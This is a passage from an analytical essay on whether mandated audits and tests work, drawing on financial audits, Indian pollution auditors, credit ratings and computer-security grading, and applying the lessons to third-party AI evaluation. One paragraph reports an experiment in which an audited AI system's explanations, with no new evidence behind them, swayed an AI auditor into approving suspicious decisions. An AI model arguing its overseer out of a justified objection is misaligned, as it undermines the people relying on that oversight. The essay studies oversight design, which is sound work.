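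A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, either. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) counts only one restatement among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms in 2025. The industry has an interest in that comparison, and it is weaker evidence than it seems that the accounts were right. Inspectors see the auditor's files and whatever the company has published, but they can't see the company's books or question its managers. If the auditor never checked the part of the accounts that contained an error, inspectors can report that she should have, but they often can't tell what she would have found.

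### The fall in 2025

The Big Four's rate fell to 8% while the PCAOB was in political trouble. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, and that the board's budget was cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a former EY partner who spent more than four decades in auditing, took office in February 2026.

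The new board has since moved to loosen some rules and reorganize. In June 2026 it proposed dropping parts of its 2024 quality-control standards, including a requirement that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. The PCAOB still has substantial resources. In November it approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needed the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

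George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved as much as the 2025 figures imply. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The chance of so large a drop by luck alone was about one in 14,000. The PCAOB published no explanation of the improvement, though it had issued a staff study about a smaller one the year before. The four firms' reports also all had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates were spread over two months. Kramer suspects that one or more of the firms persuaded the new board or the SEC to remove findings, which the law allows firms to request in private, but he admits that this is piling one speculation on another.

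Part of the improvement was visible before the new board arrived. In September 2025 the acting chair told an investor group that early results already showed fewer deficiencies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). A week later EY, which had the steepest fall of the four, forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). For the 64 audits inspected, that rate means at most six deficient audits, and the final report lists three. If anyone removed findings about EY after the forecast, they can't have removed many, unless EY already expected the removals when it made the forecast. EY credits the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

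Inspectors may still have become more lenient during 2025, when their chair had just left and their jobs were at risk. Kramer's odds rule out luck, but they don't show whether audits got better, inspections got softer, or the PCAOB chose different audits to inspect. The PCAOB warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable from year to year. A worldwide improvement doesn't explain the American one either. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, the number of inspected audits with at least one finding had risen since 2022.

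Future results may be even harder to interpret. In a June 2026 speech (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*), Logothetis called the present sample of audits "non-statistical" and said inspections should concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, with individual audits used mainly to check how the system works in practice. A good argument for this is that a bad system can spoil thousands of audits that no inspector will review. But the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. Logothetis says the aim isn't to make the reports less transparent, but outsiders could still lose much of the one regular, if imperfect, measure they have.

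### Whether inspection makes audits better

Logothetis also said that inspections had contributed meaningfully to audit quality over the years. The deficiency rates can't show whether this is true, because there are no rates from before inspections began. Researchers have instead looked for auditors who did the same kind of work without being inspected.

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States need audits under American rules, but some of their governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries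 that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but auditors seemed to work harder when the PCAOB could inspect them.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, report that when inspectors found more deficiencies in internal-control audits, auditors became more willing to give bad opinions on the controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. Because the additional bad opinions went to clients who deserved them, they are better evidence of improved auditing than a general rise in bad opinions would be.

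Both studies support the view that a supervisor can improve required audits, but neither compares required audits with voluntary ones.

### What a compulsory audit tells a lender

Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2011) made that comparison in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*. In 2004 the British government freed many more private companies from having to buy an audit. Lennox and Pittman found that credit ratings rose for the companies that kept their audits and fell for those that dropped them.

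An invented example shows why a company's rating might rise even though its audit stays the same. Suppose a lender has 100 corporate borrowers. Sixty are well run and would pay for an audit even if they didn't have to, and 2% of these default. The other 40 would rather not have their books examined, and 7% of these default. While audits are compulsory, the lender can't tell the two groups apart, so it puts each company's chance of default at 4%. Once audits become optional, only the safer companies still have them, so the lender's estimate falls to 2% for a company with an audit and rises to 7% for a company without one.

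Companies that kept their audits are the better evidence for this, because an auditor checked their accounts both before and after the change. For companies that dropped theirs, the lower rating could also reflect that nobody was checking the accounts any more.

So a lender can learn less from a compulsory audit than from a voluntary one, even when the auditor does exactly the same work, because the company's choice to be audited was itself informative. The same could happen with penetration tests, because a company that buys one voluntarily shows that it takes security seriously, and a mandate would hide that. But this isn't evidence that compulsory audits find fewer errors. A lender may also prefer the mandate despite losing this information, because an auditor will at least have looked at the books of the 40 reluctant companies.

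### Near-identical reports without a law

The most extreme recent allegation about worthless certificates comes from a market where no law requires the test. Software companies that sell to large businesses usually need a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses whether their security controls work as claimed. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software meant to get companies through this examination quickly. In *Delve* (2026), one of the startup's customers, writing anonymously as deepdelver, accused it of faking the results.

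According to deepdelver, Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, produced near-identical reports for hundreds of clients, and used accounting firms that signed whatever they received. Professional rules require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. The accusation relies partly on reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet, and partly on what deepdelver and other customers experienced. They describe a website that offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. Delve also gave deepdelver's company a public page listing its security measures before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, but the company had only had a scan.

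Delve quickly lowered its price from $15,000 to $13,000, and then to $6,000 when the customer seriously considered a rival. By then the offer included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, which would have paid the tester $30 an hour if she had received the entire fee.

When customers asked about the claims, Delve flatly denied them and blamed jealous competitors, according to deepdelver. Deepdelver is the unhappy customer who made the claims, which do not come from a court, a regulator or the accountants' professional body.

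If the account is accurate, the company fits both of the descriptions that critics of mandates give of customers. It was misled about what it was buying, and trusted Delve partly because well-known companies used it. But deepdelver admits that the company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them, and that the public page helped it win business. The company's own customers were the most exposed, since they relied on the claims and had no part in choosing the auditor.

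No law requires SOC 2, but a software company that can't sell to large businesses without the report is in much the same position as a shop that can't accept card payments without a scan. So if the allegations are true, they show that a certificate can become worthless even when no government requires it, if buyers insist on seeing one but don't examine its contents.

### Poor, worse, or worse than nothing

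People use this kind of evidence to argue that mandated tests are poor, that mandates made them poor, or that having no mandate would be better. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The best-supported claim is that mandated tests are often poor. Every scanning service in the experiment certified a shop with serious flaws, and at some groups of small audit firms, inspectors found inadequate evidence in most of the audits they examined. Large audit firms look considerably better, especially after accounting for how inspectors choose which audits to examine.

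Showing that mandates made tests worse requires a comparison with voluntary tests, and the few comparisons that exist have mixed results. The web scanners that came without a certificate missed most of the same flaws, so much of the trouble with the card industry's scans is technical. In Europe, Breuer and colleagues found that audit mandates mainly added smaller and probably weaker firms, which lowers average quality without making any existing firm's audits worse. The best evidence that a requirement can make a test worse comes from cases where somebody knew about a problem and had a reason to ignore it, such as the scanning services that let the open database pass, or the British public bodies that reportedly narrowed their tests because the CHECK scheme punished them for the results. But a large customer who demands a certificate can create the same temptation as a law, so these cases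 don't justify blaming mandates in particular.

Whether a mandate is better than none depends on what the reluctant customers would have done without it. The web shop started with 29 flaws that an outsider could find. Even the weakest service made the researchers put a password on the database, and it left 25 flaws. The best one left seven. Suppose that without a mandate 20 shops in 100 would buy the best scan and the other 80 would buy nothing. The average shop would then have 24.6 flaws. If a mandate led all 100 to buy a middling scan that leaves 18 flaws, the average would fall to 18, even though the 20 careful shops had switched to a worse scan. If all 100 bought the weakest scan, the average would be 25, slightly worse than without a mandate.

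The result also changes if more shops would have bought a good scan anyway. With 60 voluntary buyers of the best scan instead of 20, the average without a mandate would be 15.8 flaws, and a mandate would make things worse if every shop settled for the middling scan. That assumption is pessimistic because careful shops could keep buying the better scan, as many European companies kept using well-known auditors. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally serious and ignores any harm from false confidence, such as when a bank stops asking questions once it has seen the certificate. But a mandate can clearly help most where few people would otherwise test, and only if the cheapest test that qualifies finds something.

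## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the tester

Most mandates require an organization to buy a test but let it choose and pay the tester. Poor tests could come from the mandate or from this arrangement, known as the auditee-pays model. The two usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 American audit systems, for things as different as organic food, children's toys and nursing homes. In all nine that used private auditors, the audited organization chose and paid them. In the other four, a regulator chose and paid the auditors, who worked for public bodies.

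The auditee-pays model can cause trouble without a mandate, as the allegations about Delve's SOC 2 reports suggest. But a mandate probably makes it more dangerous, because it brings in customers who would rather not hear bad news and lets them pick their auditor. Finding out how much of the problem comes from the payment requires keeping a mandate in place while changing how auditors are chosen and paid, which researchers did in India.

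### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose their license.

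*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that hardly anyone trusted the audits, based on what the regulator, the auditors and the factories said. The low price was one reason for suspicion. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (just under $500), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

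Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Each factory in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever she reported. Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

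Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that still chose their own auditors. They found 59% of these factories over the legal limit for soot and dust, while the auditors had reported only 7%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a factory looks legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

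Under the new system that figure fell by 80%, to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories it was assigned than at those that hired it, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest firms.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more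 than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The mandate alone can't explain the false reports, because all 473 factories were under it and most of the false reports disappeared while it stayed in force. It still contributed, since many of the factories would presumably never have hired an auditor without it.

### Which change did the work

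Because every factory in the new system got all of the changes, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The researchers would have needed a separate group of factories for each change, and 473 factories were too few for that.

Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. Without re-checks, better-paid auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, because factories would still have chosen whom to hire. And an auditor assigned at random but paid the old price couldn't have afforded to do the work.

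The evidence about the bonus is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped at the start of the second, when the bonus began. The factories probably hadn't all suddenly become dirtier, so the auditors had probably become more accurate. But the bonus began everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Until 2011 mayors appointed their own towns' auditors, and after that auditors were assigned at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, largely because they collected more tax. The effect was biggest where mayors had been most likely to have influence over their auditors. It was also bigger when the new auditor had more expertise, so Vannutelli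 suggests there may be a trade-off between impartiality and expertise.

Credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, provide the closest thing to a separate test of whether payment matters. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and rose to match them once issuers paid. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a stronger motive to please the issuer, such as those from companies likely to pay higher fees. A higher rating isn't always a worse one, but if S&P had simply become better at rating bonds, its ratings of other bonds should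 have changed too.

There is also an argument for letting the issuer pay. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* points out that a contract between a company and its rater should make it easier for them to share private information. The company may share less with an outsider it neither chose nor hired.

Evidence from South Korea, where regulators have sometimes picked a company's financial auditor, is mixed. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* reports that companies whose auditor was picked by the regulator did less to inflate their profits through accounting adjustments. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* looked at similar adjustments, the hours auditors worked and how often they gave critical opinions, and found no improvement. Regulators picked auditors only for certain companies, which may have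 already differed from the rest. Still, taking the choice away from the client doesn't seem to guarantee a better audit.

### What Andersen had to lose

A client can influence its auditor through the audit fee, which the auditor loses if replaced, and through any other work the auditor hopes to sell. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to a 2002 U.S. Senate report on Enron's board.

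Andersen sometimes audited the results of its own consulting advice. Enron had set up companies called the Raptors, which promised to cover its losses on certain investments. But the Raptors had little to pay with except Enron's own stock and contracts to receive more of it, so they kept losses out of Enron's reported profits without moving the risk to anyone else. Andersen earned about $1.3 million for advice on the Raptors, from their creation to their end, while it was auditing Enron's accounts.

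Enron also had some say over which Andersen staff oversaw it. In March 2001, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his oversight role. Andersen's staff had many worries about Enron's accounting, but Enron's directors said nobody at Andersen had told them. At a hearing, a senator asked the former head of the board's audit committee whether he had ever heard an auditor admit to being too close to management. He said no, and that an auditor who did "would not last very long."

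The Sarbanes-Oxley limits on other work for audit clients removed much of the consulting income auditors earned from those clients. Raji and colleagues cite a study that gives these limits some support. It found that car-emissions testers with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But even if Andersen had sold Enron no consulting, it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

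Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that auditors were stricter with their biggest clients. They studied 6,747 American companies audited in 1996 by the firms then known as the Big Six, and estimated how important each company was to the local office that audited it. Among the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might go out of business if it was a more important client. Important clients in general also seemed to have less freedom to adjust their profits.

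Their explanation is that a large client is risky as well as valuable, because if the auditor misses something serious, more people hear about it and the lawsuits are bigger. Shareholders suing over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors could have claimed more than any of the big audit firms earned worldwide in a year.

Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the study to the SEC in September 2000, when the agency was considering limits on consulting for audit clients. The study is weaker evidence about consulting than about audit fees, because Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from its sales, not from what it paid. They also assumed that auditors were objective with their small clients. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors simply give way to whoever pays them most. Auditors could be stricter with large clients on average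 and still fail badly with one like Enron.

### Evaluators who depend on access

AI evaluators are funded by a mixture of donations and developer payments, according to Brundage and colleagues. An evaluator funded only by donations has no fee to lose, but she may still need the developer's permission to test a model before its release or to read internal documents. The developer can refuse, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings, or at least publicity, that could lose them access to the next model.

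Losing access could hurt a donor-funded evaluator more than losing a fee. Donors support her because she can examine things that other people can't, so if a developer denies her access, she may lose the donors as well. The developer may not have to replace her. If Enron had fired Andersen, it would still have needed another auditor, but a developer that isn't required to have outside testing can stop allowing it.

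A commenter on the online forum LessWrong compared this to having a sibling who tells you everything. If the sibling does something seriously wrong, you can tell your parents and never hear another secret, or stay quiet and become partly responsible. The commenter was responding to notes on third-party risk assessment by Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood. Buck agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning" but said Redwood was mostly free of it because it could survive without official relationships with developers.

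Analyzing evidence requires less access than producing it. Buck separates evaluators, who run tests, from assessors, who judge what all the available facts imply, and expects developers to supply most of those facts. An assessor who uses only published facts doesn't need anyone's permission, and readers can check her reasoning, but she can't discover what the developer has left out. An assessor who uses private facts may know much more, but if she publishes only her conclusion, readers can't tell whether she softened it.

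An assessor could also give a developer a bad score for refusing access, so that it gains nothing by hiding bad news. According to Buck, a project called AI Lab Watch tried something like this when it rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible, because they believed the company's security was better than its score. An assessor who gives her best guess avoids that complaint, but then a developer with something to hide is better off refusing access.

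Access can also affect what an evaluator publishes even when nobody acts improperly. Buck notes that developers have more reason to withhold information from an assessor who will use it to rank them against their rivals, and lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as deliberately very hard to use for such comparisons. That limitation may be worth accepting to learn more about the overall danger, but it makes the report less useful to a business customer who wants to know which developer is safest.

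A developer might sway an evaluator without any threat, just by having the last word. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one AI system audited another's decisions in 150 borderline cases. When the audited system couldn't reply, the auditor didn't wrongly approve any of 25 decisions. When it could reply, its explanations turned a suspicious verdict into an approval about 12% of the time, although they contained no new evidence. Telling the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%. Human evaluators may behave differently, and 25 cases is a small comparison. But neither system had money at stake, so paying evaluators differently wouldn't fix this problem, though a stricter procedure might. For example, an evaluator could be allowed to withdraw an objection only if she gets new evidence or explains in writing why it no longer matters.

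### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

In an appendix on the auditee-pays model, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives in which the payer would be insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in risky settings, or the whole industry through a levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model yet because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment is the only study they cite. A supervisor could also leave the payment arrangements unchanged and test the evaluators by giving them models with planted flaws.

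| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Possibly still the developer | A common fund | Evaluators may still compete to be lenient |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer or a common fund | Few evaluators are qualified for each job |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Insurers have little reason to care about losses above their limit |
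| Tests with flawed models | Anyone | Anyone | Evaluators may recognize the planted models |

A common fund would need only a small levy. A levy of 0.1% on the $25 billion of industry revenue that Stein and colleagues used for their staffing estimates would raise $25 million a year, enough to pay for about 40 to 80 of the cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. But if developers could still pick their evaluators, evaluators would benefit as much as before from a reputation for leniency. The fund in Gujarat avoided this because the factories had no say in who audited them.

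Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms available, all using standard methods to measure the same list of pollutants. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialized. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks. A regulator who needs a biology evaluation may have only one or two candidates, and choosing at random from a wider pool may produce an impartial evaluator who doesn't know what to look for. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, though this also gives auditor and client more time to become friendly.

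Assignment can also be expensive if the client still has to pay. South Korea greatly expanded its system in 2018, and the average audit fee at a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden*. The new law also made auditors spend more hours on each audit, which explains part of the increase. But *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, another article in the same newspaper, reports that companies complained that fees had risen twice as fast as hours. A company that can't change its auditor has little power to negotiate the fee. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the fee, as in Gujarat, but would need to know what a good evaluation costs.

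An insurer has more reason than most to want an accurate evaluation, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But it has to pay only up to the limit of its policy. Suppose a $2 million evaluation would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The evaluation would save society $100 million on average. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer would save only $1 million, which is less than the evaluation costs, so it wouldn't buy one. Insurers could therefore be much more willing to pay for tests of ordinary failures, such as faulty code or leaked customer data, than for tests of the rare catastrophes that worry many evaluators most.

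Planting flaws in models would let a supervisor check AI evaluators, as the returning engineers checked the auditors in Gujarat. The engineers could measure the same chimney again, but when two AI evaluators disagree about what a model can do, there may be no one who knows which is right. A supervisor who has planted the flaw herself knows the answer. She would need more than one flawed model. Suppose a careful evaluator finds 80% of planted flaws and a careless one finds 40%. A single miss would be weak evidence about either. With ten flawed models and a pass mark of seven, the careful evaluator would pass 88% of the time and the careless one about 5%. The supervisor should also include some sound models, or an evaluator could pass by calling every model dangerous.

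At the prices Brundage and colleagues guess, ten full audits would cost at least $3 million per evaluator, so these tests would have to be much shorter. They would also have to be hard to recognize, because people in AI tend to know when a developer has finished training a big new model, and an evaluator who could spot the real one might go easier on it than on the others. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. And somebody would have to keep a deliberately dangerous model from being stolen or released by mistake.

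A government could combine these methods, as Gujarat did, by assigning evaluators, paying them from a fund and checking their work. It would also need to make sure the evaluators had access. The factories in Gujarat were already supposed to let auditors in, and the regulator could shut down a factory that didn't submit a report. An evaluator assigned to an AI developer would need a similar right to see the model and the relevant records, with a penalty for the developer if it refused. Otherwise the developer could still decide what the evaluator saw.

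## Whether routine testing displaces deeper research

Routine testing displaces research if it leaves less research than there would have been without it. Growth in the number of testers doesn't show this, even though an evaluator, however impartial and well paid, spends hours on tests that she could have spent on research. Suppose a field starts with 50 testers and 100 researchers, and ten years later has 500 testers and 150 researchers. Researchers have gone from two thirds of the field to less than a quarter. If there would have been 200 researchers without the growth in testing, that growth displaced 50. If there would have been only 120, because testing brought in money and students that later moved into research, it added 30.

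Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the boom, so the best substitute is a comparison with people or organizations that the boom affected less. Economists have made that comparison for accountants' working time. The evidence on what audit firms publish and on government research into secure computers comes mostly from histories, some written by participants.

### Accountants' time after Sarbanes-Oxley

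The Sarbanes-Oxley Act suddenly increased the need for auditing at public companies, and accountants take years to train. In *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets*, Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland (2019) studied what happened to private companies and nonprofits that used the same accountants but weren't covered by the act.

A private company seeking a bank loan can submit accounts with an accountant's report, a tax return, or figures it prepared itself. The accountant's report may be a full audit, a lighter check called a review, or a compilation, in which the accountant gives no assurance that the figures are right. Duguay and colleagues studied about two million statements that American banks collected between 1995 and 2011. The share with an accountant's report fell by 6.3 percentage points between 2003 and 2005, or about 12% of its level before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

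That figure somewhat overstates the shortage. The share was unusually high in 2003, probably because some auditors had just left the public-company market and were looking for other clients. From 2004 to 2009 the share averaged 2.2 points below the long-term trend, and by 2010 it had recovered.

The study tested whether a shortage of accountants caused the fall. Most American companies end their financial year in December, so accountants are overworked in the first months of the year and have spare time in summer. A shortage should therefore hurt companies with December year-ends most, and the fall was larger in industries where more companies had December year-ends.

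Nonprofits that spend at least $500,000 a year in federal grants must have an audit and can't offer a tax return instead, and they disclose their accounting fees. Duguay and colleagues followed 8,123 of these nonprofits between 2000 and 2009. Some used audit firms that took on the new internal-control audits of public companies, and others used firms that didn't. The firms that took on these audits started in different years, depending on when the law first applied to their clients.

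Before an audit firm started the new work, its nonprofit clients' fees moved in line with other nonprofits' fees. Afterward, those clients paid an extra 5.4%, which more than doubled the fee increase they would otherwise have faced. They also became more than twice as likely to change auditors. The full effect may have been larger, because firms without the new work probably lost staff to firms that had it, which would have raised fees in the comparison group too.

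The market later adjusted. The number of firms with at least five nonprofit clients rose 26%, from 54 to 68. Market concentration fell by more than half within five years of the act, roughly the change from ten equal-sized firms to more than twenty. But firms that focused on public companies had only 6.1% of the nonprofit market in 2013, compared with the 16.4% expected from the pattern in 2000. Many firms had come to specialize in one kind of client. Duguay and colleagues treat the figures on the number of firms and market concentration as descriptive, so the act may not explain all of the change.

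This is good evidence that required testing can displace other work, but the displaced work was accounting for other clients, not research. Full audits of private companies didn't fall measurably, perhaps because lenders or shareholders required them by contract, while reviews fell by about 5% and compilations by about 8%. When required work grows faster than the number of people who can do it, firms seem to cut optional work first. Research rarely has a customer waiting for it, so it might be even easier to postpone.

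### What audit firms stopped writing

Partners at the large audit firms used to argue in print about contested accounting questions, where a company's reported profit depends on which of several defensible rules it follows. In 1986 the accounting historian Stephen Zeff published a study of how this writing had declined. One possible reason was competition for clients. A partner who publicly favors a stricter rule may alienate current and prospective clients that use a looser one.

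Competition had increased. Walker and Doll (1988), in *The Relative Importance of Auditing to the Accounting Profession*, describe how the profession's institute dropped its bans on advertising, soliciting clients and competitive bidding in the late 1970s, under threat of antitrust action. Some firms then bid less than half their standard rates to win an audit. The number of public companies changing auditors rose from 194 in 1978 to more than 700 in 1987. Zeff (2003), in *How the U.S. Accounting Profession Got Where It Is Today*, counts the Federal Trade Commission's actions among the events that changed the profession. In 1980 William Gregory, the outgoing chairman of the institute's board, was already warning members about "a preoccupation with the bottom line".

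Zeff's earlier study listed explanations besides competition, and several seem plausible. After 1973 a new standards board invited comments on its proposals, so some of the firms' opinions may have moved from articles into letters to the board. A firm worried about lawsuits might not want its partners' opinions in print, where an opposing lawyer could quote them. Accounting journals had also become more academic, with methods borrowed from other disciplines, which left less room for essays by practitioners.

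The audit mandate is an unlikely cause of the decline, because it was about 50 years old by 1986 and firms had published plenty of this writing under it. Auditing's share of the eight largest firms' revenue fell from 63% in 1983 to 56% in 1987, according to Walker and Doll, while consulting's share rose from 15% to 20%. Auditing revenue still grew by 9% to 14% a year, but consulting revenue grew faster every year. If other work left partners less time to write, consulting is at least as likely a cause as auditing. Walker and Doll worked for Price Waterhouse and wanted to show that auditing was still a good business, so they had no obvious reason to understate its share.

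The mandate may have mattered indirectly. Companies had to buy audits, and Walker and Doll report that many executives thought the big firms' audits were interchangeable and chose on price. A firm that has cut its fees has less money to pay partners for writing that it won't bill to a client. If so, the mandate helped displace the writing only because audits had become a commodity. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared firms under heavy price pressure with firms under less.

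### From break-ins to provable security

Testing can also prompt research. The tiger teams that attacked US government computers in the early 1970s usually got in. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), serious attempts seemed to succeed even after someone had spent a lot of money closing the holes from the previous attempt. Roger Schell, one of the two Air Force officers who reported breaking into Multics in 1974, thought testing and patching would never produce a secure system. If a system survived an attack, that might only mean the attackers lacked skill or imagination.

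In 1972 Schell commissioned a panel of experts, which estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because people with different security clearances couldn't safely share a computer. The panel proposed an $8 million research program built around Schell's idea of a "security kernel".

Operating systems were too large to check completely, and mistakes in many parts of them could let an intruder in. A security kernel is a small program underneath the rest of the operating system that approves or refuses every request to use a file or device. If the kernel works, mistakes elsewhere can't expose secrets, so checkers can concentrate on the kernel. An early demonstration version had only about 1,000 instructions.

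To check a kernel, researchers needed an exact definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organization MITRE, wrote one as a set of mathematical rules. One rule stops users from reading files above their clearance. Another guards against malicious programs by stopping a program that is reading a secret file from writing to a less secret one. If a spy has altered a general's text editor, for example, the editor runs with the general's clearance and can open a top-secret plan. Without the second rule, it could quietly copy the plan into a file that anyone can read.

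Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts out secure and every change follows the rules, it stays secure. Schell thought the great advantage of this approach over penetration testing was that a proof about the kernel would also cover attacks its designers had never thought of.

Real computers turned out to be harder to secure than the model. A program with access to secrets could, for instance, open and close an unclassified file in a pattern. Another program that kept trying to change the file would find it locked or unlocked, and could read the pattern as ones and zeros, without either program breaking the rules. Proving that a kernel's code did what the model required was also extremely slow. One project in the early 1980s suggested that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, one specialist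 would have needed between 33 and 100 years to verify a kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, later wrote with almost 50,000 statements.

Funding was a problem before any grading scheme existed. Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the Air Force never fully supported Schell's project to rebuild Multics around a kernel, partly because some senior officers believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The project ended in 1976, but by the late 1970s ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was helping to pay for at least four attempts to build secure systems.

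### Grades for commercial products

In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research and then moved to the Defense Department's head office, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria and grade the products that computer companies already sold. It set up an evaluation center in 1981 and published the criteria, the Orange Book, in 1983. A guide for computer companies, NCSC's *Trusted Product Evaluations*, traces the grades back to the research of the 1970s. (The NCSC, or National Computer Security Center, was the evaluation center's later name.)

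The scheme needed the same experts as the research. Schell became the center's deputy director, and Marvin Schaefer, a researcher who had worked on secure systems since the 1960s, became its chief scientist. But Schaefer explains in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that many other experienced people refused to become evaluators because they wanted to build products instead of reviewing other people's work. Their refusal probably kept some of them in development but made the evaluations worse. The center hired recent graduates, and computer companies complained that the evaluators knew less than the people they were evaluating.

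The evaluations then delayed the products. Whenever the wording of the Orange Book was unclear, the center's staff went through rounds of proposals and comments that could take years, while companies waited to learn whether they had to change a design. Some gave up because their hardware had become obsolete by then. Lipner adds that companies hired staff or contractors to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the developers.

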